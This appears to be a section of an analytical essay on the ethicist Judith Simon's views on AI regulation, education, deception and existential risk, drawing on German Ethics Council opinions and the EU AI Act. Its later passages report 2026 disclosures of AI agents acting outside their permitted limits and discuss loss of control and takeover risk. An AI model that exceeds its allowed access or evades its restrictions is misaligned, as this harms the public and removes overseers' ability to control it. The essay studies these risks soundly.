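In medicine, the Council holds that all relevant patients must have access to an AI application once careful studies have shown it to be better than conventional methods. This standard can now be applied to AI-supported mammography screening, which a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared with conventional screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were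 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides good evidence that AI improves detection, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The Council did not specify which of these outcomes an application has to improve.

Most images in that trial were each read by only one radiologist, so the software largely replaced the second reader. The Council would allow this, since it rejects only the full replacement of doctors, which it considers unjustifiable even during staff shortages. It also wants training to prevent doctors from losing their skills. The trial cannot show whether radiologists who work with AI for ten years still read images well without it.

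The Council recommends that tools for schools be evaluated more strictly the more of a teacher's work they replace. A vocabulary trainer is therefore easier to justify than a tutoring system that takes over a whole subject. The members agreed that using software to estimate pupils' attention and emotions from classroom video or audio was not justified with the technology then available, but they disagreed about future use. Some would accept it if it demonstrably improved learning without intruding unacceptably on privacy or autonomy, while others wanted schools to ban attention monitoring altogether. The Council did not name the members on either side, so the opinion does not show where Simon stood.

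Social media companies earn money by keeping people's attention, and the Council says this favours sensational and hateful posts. It acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much this harms public debate, but recommends considering a public European platform alongside the commercial ones, perhaps under a foundation independent of the state. People could then leave the commercial platforms without giving up digital communication, an option Simon had found missing in her earlier work on search engines and apps.

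Simon also presented ten themes that run through all the sectors. Four concern people's options for action: their expansion and reduction, the use of AI predictions as knowledge, the danger of judging individuals by statistical groups, and the loss of skills. The next two are protecting privacy against surveillance and using data for the common good. Two more are dependence on digital infrastructure, and technologies that become hard to remove or are put to new uses, including misuse. The last two are discrimination, and transparency together with control and responsibility. Here Simon said that requirements must be stricter the more deeply a system intervenes in people's lives and the harder it is to avoid, a graded rule much like the Data Ethics Commission's scale.

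Simon's 2020 article on value sensitive design left open who should choose between conflicting measures of fairness. The Council takes up this question in its discussion of discrimination. It does not want developers to make the choice, and calls for democratic procedures and institutions that can revise it as often as necessary. The Council does not describe these institutions, so an authority about to buy a scoring system would still not know whom to consult.

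### Whether reason needs a body

According to the press digest Perlentaucher, the journalist Björn Hayer welcomed the opinion in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* as the legacy of the Enlightenment. The opinion's philosophical part is more open to dispute than its recommendations.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. For example, the belief that it is raining is the state that the sight of rain normally causes and that leads people to take an umbrella. On this view, it makes no difference in principle whether neurons or computer chips play that role. The German Ethics Council objects that this account leaves out what it is like to have an experience. It also cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. In the Council's reading, the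 knowledge of Chinese belongs to the people who wrote the instructions. This reading fits older translation programs better than language models, which acquire their abilities in training without anyone writing out the rules.

The Council's main argument is that human reason is embodied. People learn to think by living in a body among other people, with something at stake for them. A functionalist can accept that humans come to reason this way but deny that everything that reasons must do so. Engineers can also put a program into a robot with cameras and hands. The Council could answer that nothing matters to the robot, whatever its sensors record. But then the argument depends on whether a machine can have experiences, which there is no agreed way to test.

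In paragraph 55 of the summary, the Council concludes from embodiment that it is "not possible to simulate thinking per se", and that this implies a limit to how far AI can develop. A mathematical proof released in 2026 makes this hard to defend as a claim about performance. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* after computers had checked every step. Finding such a proof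 was among the hardest intellectual tasks people had set themselves, and Claude did much of it without a human body or upbringing.

The proof does not show that Claude understands prime numbers as Alpöge does, or understands anything at all. The computer check establishes that the steps are correct, but not what happened in the system that found them. The Council can therefore still maintain that machines lack understanding, and the rest of its opinion requires only that claim. It defines strong AI as having mental states and insight in addition to even a perfect simulation of human cognition, which allows for perfect simulation without understanding. Paragraph 55 makes a stronger claim, and it is a poor basis for predicting which tasks AI will never perform.

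The recommendations on responsibility hold whether or not AI systems think. An employment office chooses to use a forecasting system, can stop using it, and owes the jobseeker an explanation. These are sufficient reasons to hold the office responsible.

### Children, social media and chatbots

In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, prompted the German Ethics Council to examine the protection of children online (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Pressemitteilung 06/2026*, 2026). Several countries were then planning minimum ages for social media, and Australia barred under-16s from having accounts that December. The Council published *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026) on 11 June 2026. In *Deutscher Ethikrat sagt „Nein“ zu Social-Media-Verbot*, Meineck (2026) identifies Simon as the Council's spokesperson for the publication.

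The Council opposes a blanket minimum age. It argues that the risks come from particular features, such as endless feeds, and that children of the same age differ in maturity. A ban would also cut young people off from friends and information, and leave other services untouched. At the launch, Simon compared a ban to driving a lawnmower over a vegetable bed when one could dig out the dandelions (Frister and Simon, 2026, *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme „Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung“*). The Council wants the EU to prohibit features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well as children, and schools to restrict private devices.

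Some content would still need age limits, which the Council proposes to enforce in three stages. Parents enter the child's age when they set up a phone, which then blocks unsuitable content. The phone can also estimate the user's age with its camera or check an official document, provided that it passes on only that the user is old enough. For pornography and other content that the law bars minors from accessing, providers also have to verify that the proof of age belongs to the person using it. The Council recommends the EU's planned digital wallet for this, as long as nobody can link a person's visits to different services.

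Early findings from Australia suggest that many teenagers get around the ban. This is weaker evidence against a ban than it seems, because a law can reduce use without ending it. The Council's alternative also depends on the EU enforcing its platform rules much better than before, and the Council concedes that many people doubt this will happen soon enough.

Each recommendation names who should carry it out, such as platforms, parents or the European Commission, an approach the Council calls multi-actor responsibility. This comes closer to dividing duties than Simon's Onlife chapter did. The Council holds providers mainly responsible for the safety of their services, but makes parents the first to control access, while acknowledging that many lack the time or knowledge. The ban on addictive features and the checks on the device would reduce the burden on individuals that Simon and Shklovski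 criticised, but parents would still carry much of that burden until both measures are in place.

The opinion discusses AI more than the public debate about social media did. In Germany, 84% of 12- to 19-year-olds used AI tools in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. The Council fears that children who hand too many tasks to AI will never learn basic skills. It also fears that chatbots which simulate a personal relationship may make children emotionally dependent or give them harmful advice, for example about self-harm. If a law barred children only from social media, they might turn to chatbots instead.

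The Council also identifies a gap in the law. The EU's Digital Services Act protects minors on platforms that publish users' content, which excludes most chatbots. The AI Act applies to chatbots but lacks explicit, easily applied rules on protecting minors, and the German states' treaty on youth media protection covers chatbots only partly. The Council therefore recommends extending the treaty and creating risk-based European rules for generative AI, modelled on those for platforms.

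That pattern may suit chatbots less well. A platform can switch off an endless feed and keep the rest of its service, but the same patient, friendly answers that let a chatbot help a child with homework may also lead a lonely child to become attached to it.

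## Interviews and essays on generative AI, existential risk and regulation

The members of the German Ethics Council had to agree on what they wrote about chatbots in their opinions. In interviews, Simon speaks only for herself, although the interviewer chooses the topic.

### Immature products and the open letters of 2023

A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Simon discussed it in *„KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument“* (2023), an interview with the German foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*. She was less worried about AI developing on its own than about people who put "immature technologies" on the market for profit and leave the consequences to others. She compared ChatGPT's release to a false start in a race among companies such as Google and Microsoft. She admitted that the development had overtaken her, even though she worked on the subject, and said many computer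 scientists felt the same. She attributed ChatGPT's effect less to a technical breakthrough than to free access over the Internet, which OpenAI had chosen to offer despite knowing about problems such as bias.

The interview also covers two open letters. One, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Simon was sympathetic at first. She said a pause button would be good, whether or not it was realistic, and she knew some of the early signatories from joint research. She distrusted others, such as Elon Musk, who had an AI project of his own. Simon shared the concerns about privacy, bias and discrimination but rejected the scenario of AI taking over the world. She thought many people had signed to send a signal, without believing in that scenario either.

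The letter of May 2023 angered Simon because the people who had pushed ChatGPT onto the market were now acting as if they had nothing to do with it, which she called "simply absurd". In her view, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was treating AI as a force of nature and not as his company's product. The letter was a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention a pause, although the interviewers had introduced both letters as calls to suspend training and Simon also called this one a moratorium appeal. The lack of a call for a pause weakens her charge of absurdity, since Altman was not demanding a halt to work he was continuing. But the statement also made no specific demands of his company, which supports her complaint about responsibility.

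Her criticism of the signatories' behaviour leaves open whether they were right, because someone can build a dangerous product and still describe the danger correctly. The signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading computer scientists who were not selling a chatbot.

Simon saw the greatest danger in systems that predict who will repay a loan or commit a crime. These systems learn from records of an unjust past and perpetuate its injustices unless people actively counteract them. She therefore called AI a conservative instrument and expected people who are already disadvantaged to suffer the most harm.

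### Four kinds of deception

Simon developed these ideas in *Generative AI* (2024), a discussion paper for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, written with the legal scholar Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. The paper illustrates the idea of a conservative instrument with a system that has data from 1950 and would still decide by the standards of 1950. The Leopoldina notes that papers in this series do not necessarily represent a consensus of their authors, but at least two of the ideas are recognisably Simon's. These are the conservative instrument and a "fourfold deception", for which the paper cites a statement Simon gave to a Bundestag committee in April 2023.

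People may not realise that they are talking to a machine, which matters more in psychotherapy than in customer service. Even if they know, they may believe that it understands them, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. Fraudsters and propagandists can use generated voices, images and texts to deceive people. When a company builds generative AI into a search engine or a PDF reader, users may not notice whether a click opens an existing document or produces a new text.

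This last deception affects the advice Simon gave in 2010. Readers of Wikipedia could follow a reference or open an article's history, but an answer newly generated by a company's model may have neither. Many products may also use the same model and repeat its errors, so a reader who compares two of them may see the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation.

Explanations can deceive as well. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan and a second program explains that the applicant is too old and earns too little. Simon and colleagues argue that there is no single real reason to report when the software is a complex neural network. Explanation programs look for plausible reasons afterwards, and different methods often find different ones. A bank could pair a discriminatory system with a program that always supplies harmless reasons, and an outside examiner could not detect it. Simon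 and colleagues therefore recommend simpler models, such as decision trees, wherever people are entitled to an explanation, even if the results are less accurate. They would accept opaque models for drafting an email. This qualifies Simon's early demand for transparency, because an explanation that nobody can check may create undeserved trust in the system.

They also found it hard to imagine a method that could trace why a language model produced a particular text. Their doubt was justified for complete explanations but too pessimistic for partial ones, since researchers can now partly trace how a model arrives at an output.

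Simon and colleagues also describe how people lose control as software takes over more of a decision. Someone who uses AI to draft a job application still decides what to send. An official who may overrule a system only in exceptional cases has less control, and a user whose software contains AI that they cannot switch off or correct has none. With so many companies and users involved, each can blame another. Simon and colleagues describe this diffusion of responsibility more precisely than Simon did in her Onlife chapter, but they still don't say how to divide the responsibility.

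### Learning and research with generative AI

Simon also speaks about education as a teacher. She discusses the Ethics Council's opinion on humans and machines in *Werkstatt Gespräch*, a podcast by the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The Council had disagreed about whether software should ever be allowed to monitor pupils' attention in class. Simon says she is "very sceptical" of the technology and considers its use unjustified. This puts her closer to the members who wanted a ban, though she doesn't say which side she took when she describes the two positions.

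Simon was more interested in who may use pupils' data, and for what. Shy pupils may dare to make mistakes with a language app because no teacher is watching, but this advantage disappears if the app's records count towards their grades. At her own university, she could see on the learning platform when students had been online, and she asked whether a lecturer should know this at all.

In *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("Thinking remains compulsory", 2025), Sommer asked Simon about universities. Simon called the launch of ChatGPT "doubly negligent", because companies had released an unfinished system and then stoked fears of AI themselves. Her main concern was how students become experts. A programmer can let ChatGPT write code and only check the result, but needs years of writing code by hand to spot errors quickly. Students have the same incentive as everyone else to skip that practice.

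Simon adapts her exams to what a course is meant to teach. If students should learn to read difficult texts, she examines them orally and allows handwritten notes. If they should learn to write, they could write in class and comment on one another's drafts. She accepts that students use generative AI anyway and that employers expect it, but denies that lecturers must therefore teach with it, because a university should teach people to think critically and not just prepare them to work efficiently. She would still explain to students how AI works and where it fails.

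Simon's rule of thumb is that universities should always check how the tools they adopt affect people who are already marginalised and have the least power. They should also look at how a tool fits into the institution's routines, because this influences whether people trust it appropriately or too much.

Universität Hamburg lists two more interviews on these subjects. In October 2025 Simon appeared on a Deutschlandfunk podcast, in an episode titled "AI language models undermine scientific studies". In April 2026 she discussed AI in schools with the education website bildungsklick, under the headline "Who benefits and who doesn't?" Editors usually write such titles, so the titles show what she discussed more reliably than what she thinks.

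### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, according to *KI-Entwicklung pausieren*, a German version of its text. It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. That month the radio station WDR 5 interviewed Simon about a pause. The announcement of the interview said that Anthropic was demanding an interruption for now, which goes further than the company's text.

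In September Anthropic's chief executive called for better control and slower development across the industry, and other AI executives agreed. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, a collection of researchers' statements, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) supported regulation and evaluation and described the risks as real but hard to measure.

Two days later, Deutschlandfunk broadcast a radio interview with Simon, *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026). As the title indicates, she thought slowing AI development was not enough and wanted developers to make AI safer first. According to the broadcaster's summary, she accused them of negligence for connecting such powerful systems to the Internet and said that rules could not control the systems. She had accused companies of carelessness since 2023, mostly over biased or false output, but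 now she was also concerned about what a powerful system can do once it is online.

In *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*, an interview in the newspaper *taz* on 12 October, Bergt (2026) asked Simon whether AI was as great a danger as the climate crisis and wars. Simon found this hard to quantify. She replied that "AI is a danger", but in a different way from how people usually portray it. She added that the public debate was mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In the Leopoldina paper, she and her co-authors had listed the end of humanity among "pseudo debates" that distract from urgent risks. Her answer to Bergt is more cautious because it doesn't dismiss the question, but it doesn't commit her to the view that AI might end humanity.

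### Whether loss of control is a pseudo debate

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Leopoldina paper rejects both this debate and claims that chatbots are conscious, on the grounds that current systems recognise and recombine patterns without understanding them. But the argument for existential risk requires a system that pursues goals very capably, whose goals or methods conflict with what people want, and that people cannot stop in time. Such a system would not need consciousness or understanding, just as a chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it understands what a game is.

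The concern became more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their permitted limits. Frischholz, in *KI und Kontrollverlust*, writes of swarms of agents vandalising the Internet and finds it remarkable how surprised the companies seem. The strongest reply to Simon starts from this surprise, which suggests that the developers had not intended what their agents did. If developers cannot reliably keep today's agents within their limits, they have little reason to expect that they can control much more capable ones.

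These cases are still far from a takeover. *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (Fersen, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, although relevant abilities were advancing. But that report came out before the two companies disclosed these cases, and AI has improved quickly since.

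Simon can answer that companies remain responsible for what they build. Somebody decided to give these agents tools and a connection to the outside world, and saying that "the AI got out of control" hides that decision. This is a good answer to whom to blame. It also suggests restricting what a system can reach until its developers have shown that it is safe.

But it doesn't show that the danger is small. In 2023 Simon contrasted AI that develops independently with companies that act carelessly, and the 2026 cases combined elements of both. The companies had given their agents too much freedom, and the agents used it in ways the companies had not intended. Assigning responsibility afterwards also works only if someone can still compensate the victims and correct the mistake. Nobody could do that after an irreversible loss of control, which is why those who fear it want proof of safety in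 advance. Simon's demand in September that developers make AI safer first is close to theirs.

The Leopoldina paper's other objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Politicians and journalists have limited time, so a committee hearing or talk show about extinction can take the place of one about present harms. But the effect on the public seems to be small. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, so they cannot show how parliaments or funders divide their attention.

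Some policies also help against both discrimination and loss of control, such as letting regulators inspect models and requiring companies to report serious incidents. Other measures help with only one of these problems. Auditing hiring software for bias will not reveal whether an agent evades its restrictions, and a secure test environment does not help a jobseeker who got an unfair score. The two subjects therefore do compete for some money and expertise, but that is no reason to call either a pseudo debate.

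### Regulating people and the AI Act

When IP asked in 2023 whether anyone could regulate AI, Simon replied that laws can regulate the people who develop or use it. She said incentives and penalties work very well if the penalties are high enough to hurt. She thought a single European country had too little weight, so she wanted the EU to act together, and she believed the world would ultimately need a global agreement. Her example was Italy, which had temporarily stopped ChatGPT under the EU's data protection law.

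This is compatible with the remark from September 2026 that rules cannot control the systems, although the two seem to contradict each other. A law can require a company to disconnect a system from the Internet and set a fine for refusing, but it cannot make the system follow instructions. Rules for people therefore have to take effect before a system does damage, which makes inspections more important than fines.

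The AI Act takes this approach for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The threshold applies to the model, but the duties fall on its provider, who must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3% ...* (2026). A company that expects to earn far more by being first might accept such a fine, so the power to restrict a model's access to the European market is a stronger threat.

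In 2024, Simon and colleagues criticized the Act and other laws for doing too little, or nothing, about many of the risks they had described. The criticism applies to some kinds of deception more than others. The Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content, but such labels do little to stop users from believing that a chatbot understands them.

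As a member of the AI Act's scientific panel, Simon can now advise on how the European Commission enforces the Act. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). More than 1,000 people applied for the two-year appointments, according to Universität Hamburg (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, but the panel makes its formal decisions collectively, so Simon's own position will be no clearer from them than it was from the Ethics Council's opinions.

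The panel advises the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI, on how to classify and test models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can also issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request countermeasures. A third of the members, or 20 of the 60, can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. Individual experts may help evaluate models. The panel itself cannot fine companies or take models off the market.

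Several of Simon's colleagues on the panel take existential risk seriously, including Bengio, who signed both open letters of 2023, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long worked on the subject at Cambridge. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents of loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Simon's view that companies are responsible applies directly to incidents of loss of control, but the law may not. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models that are not yet on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company whose agent causes harm during an internal test could argue that the exemption covers the test.
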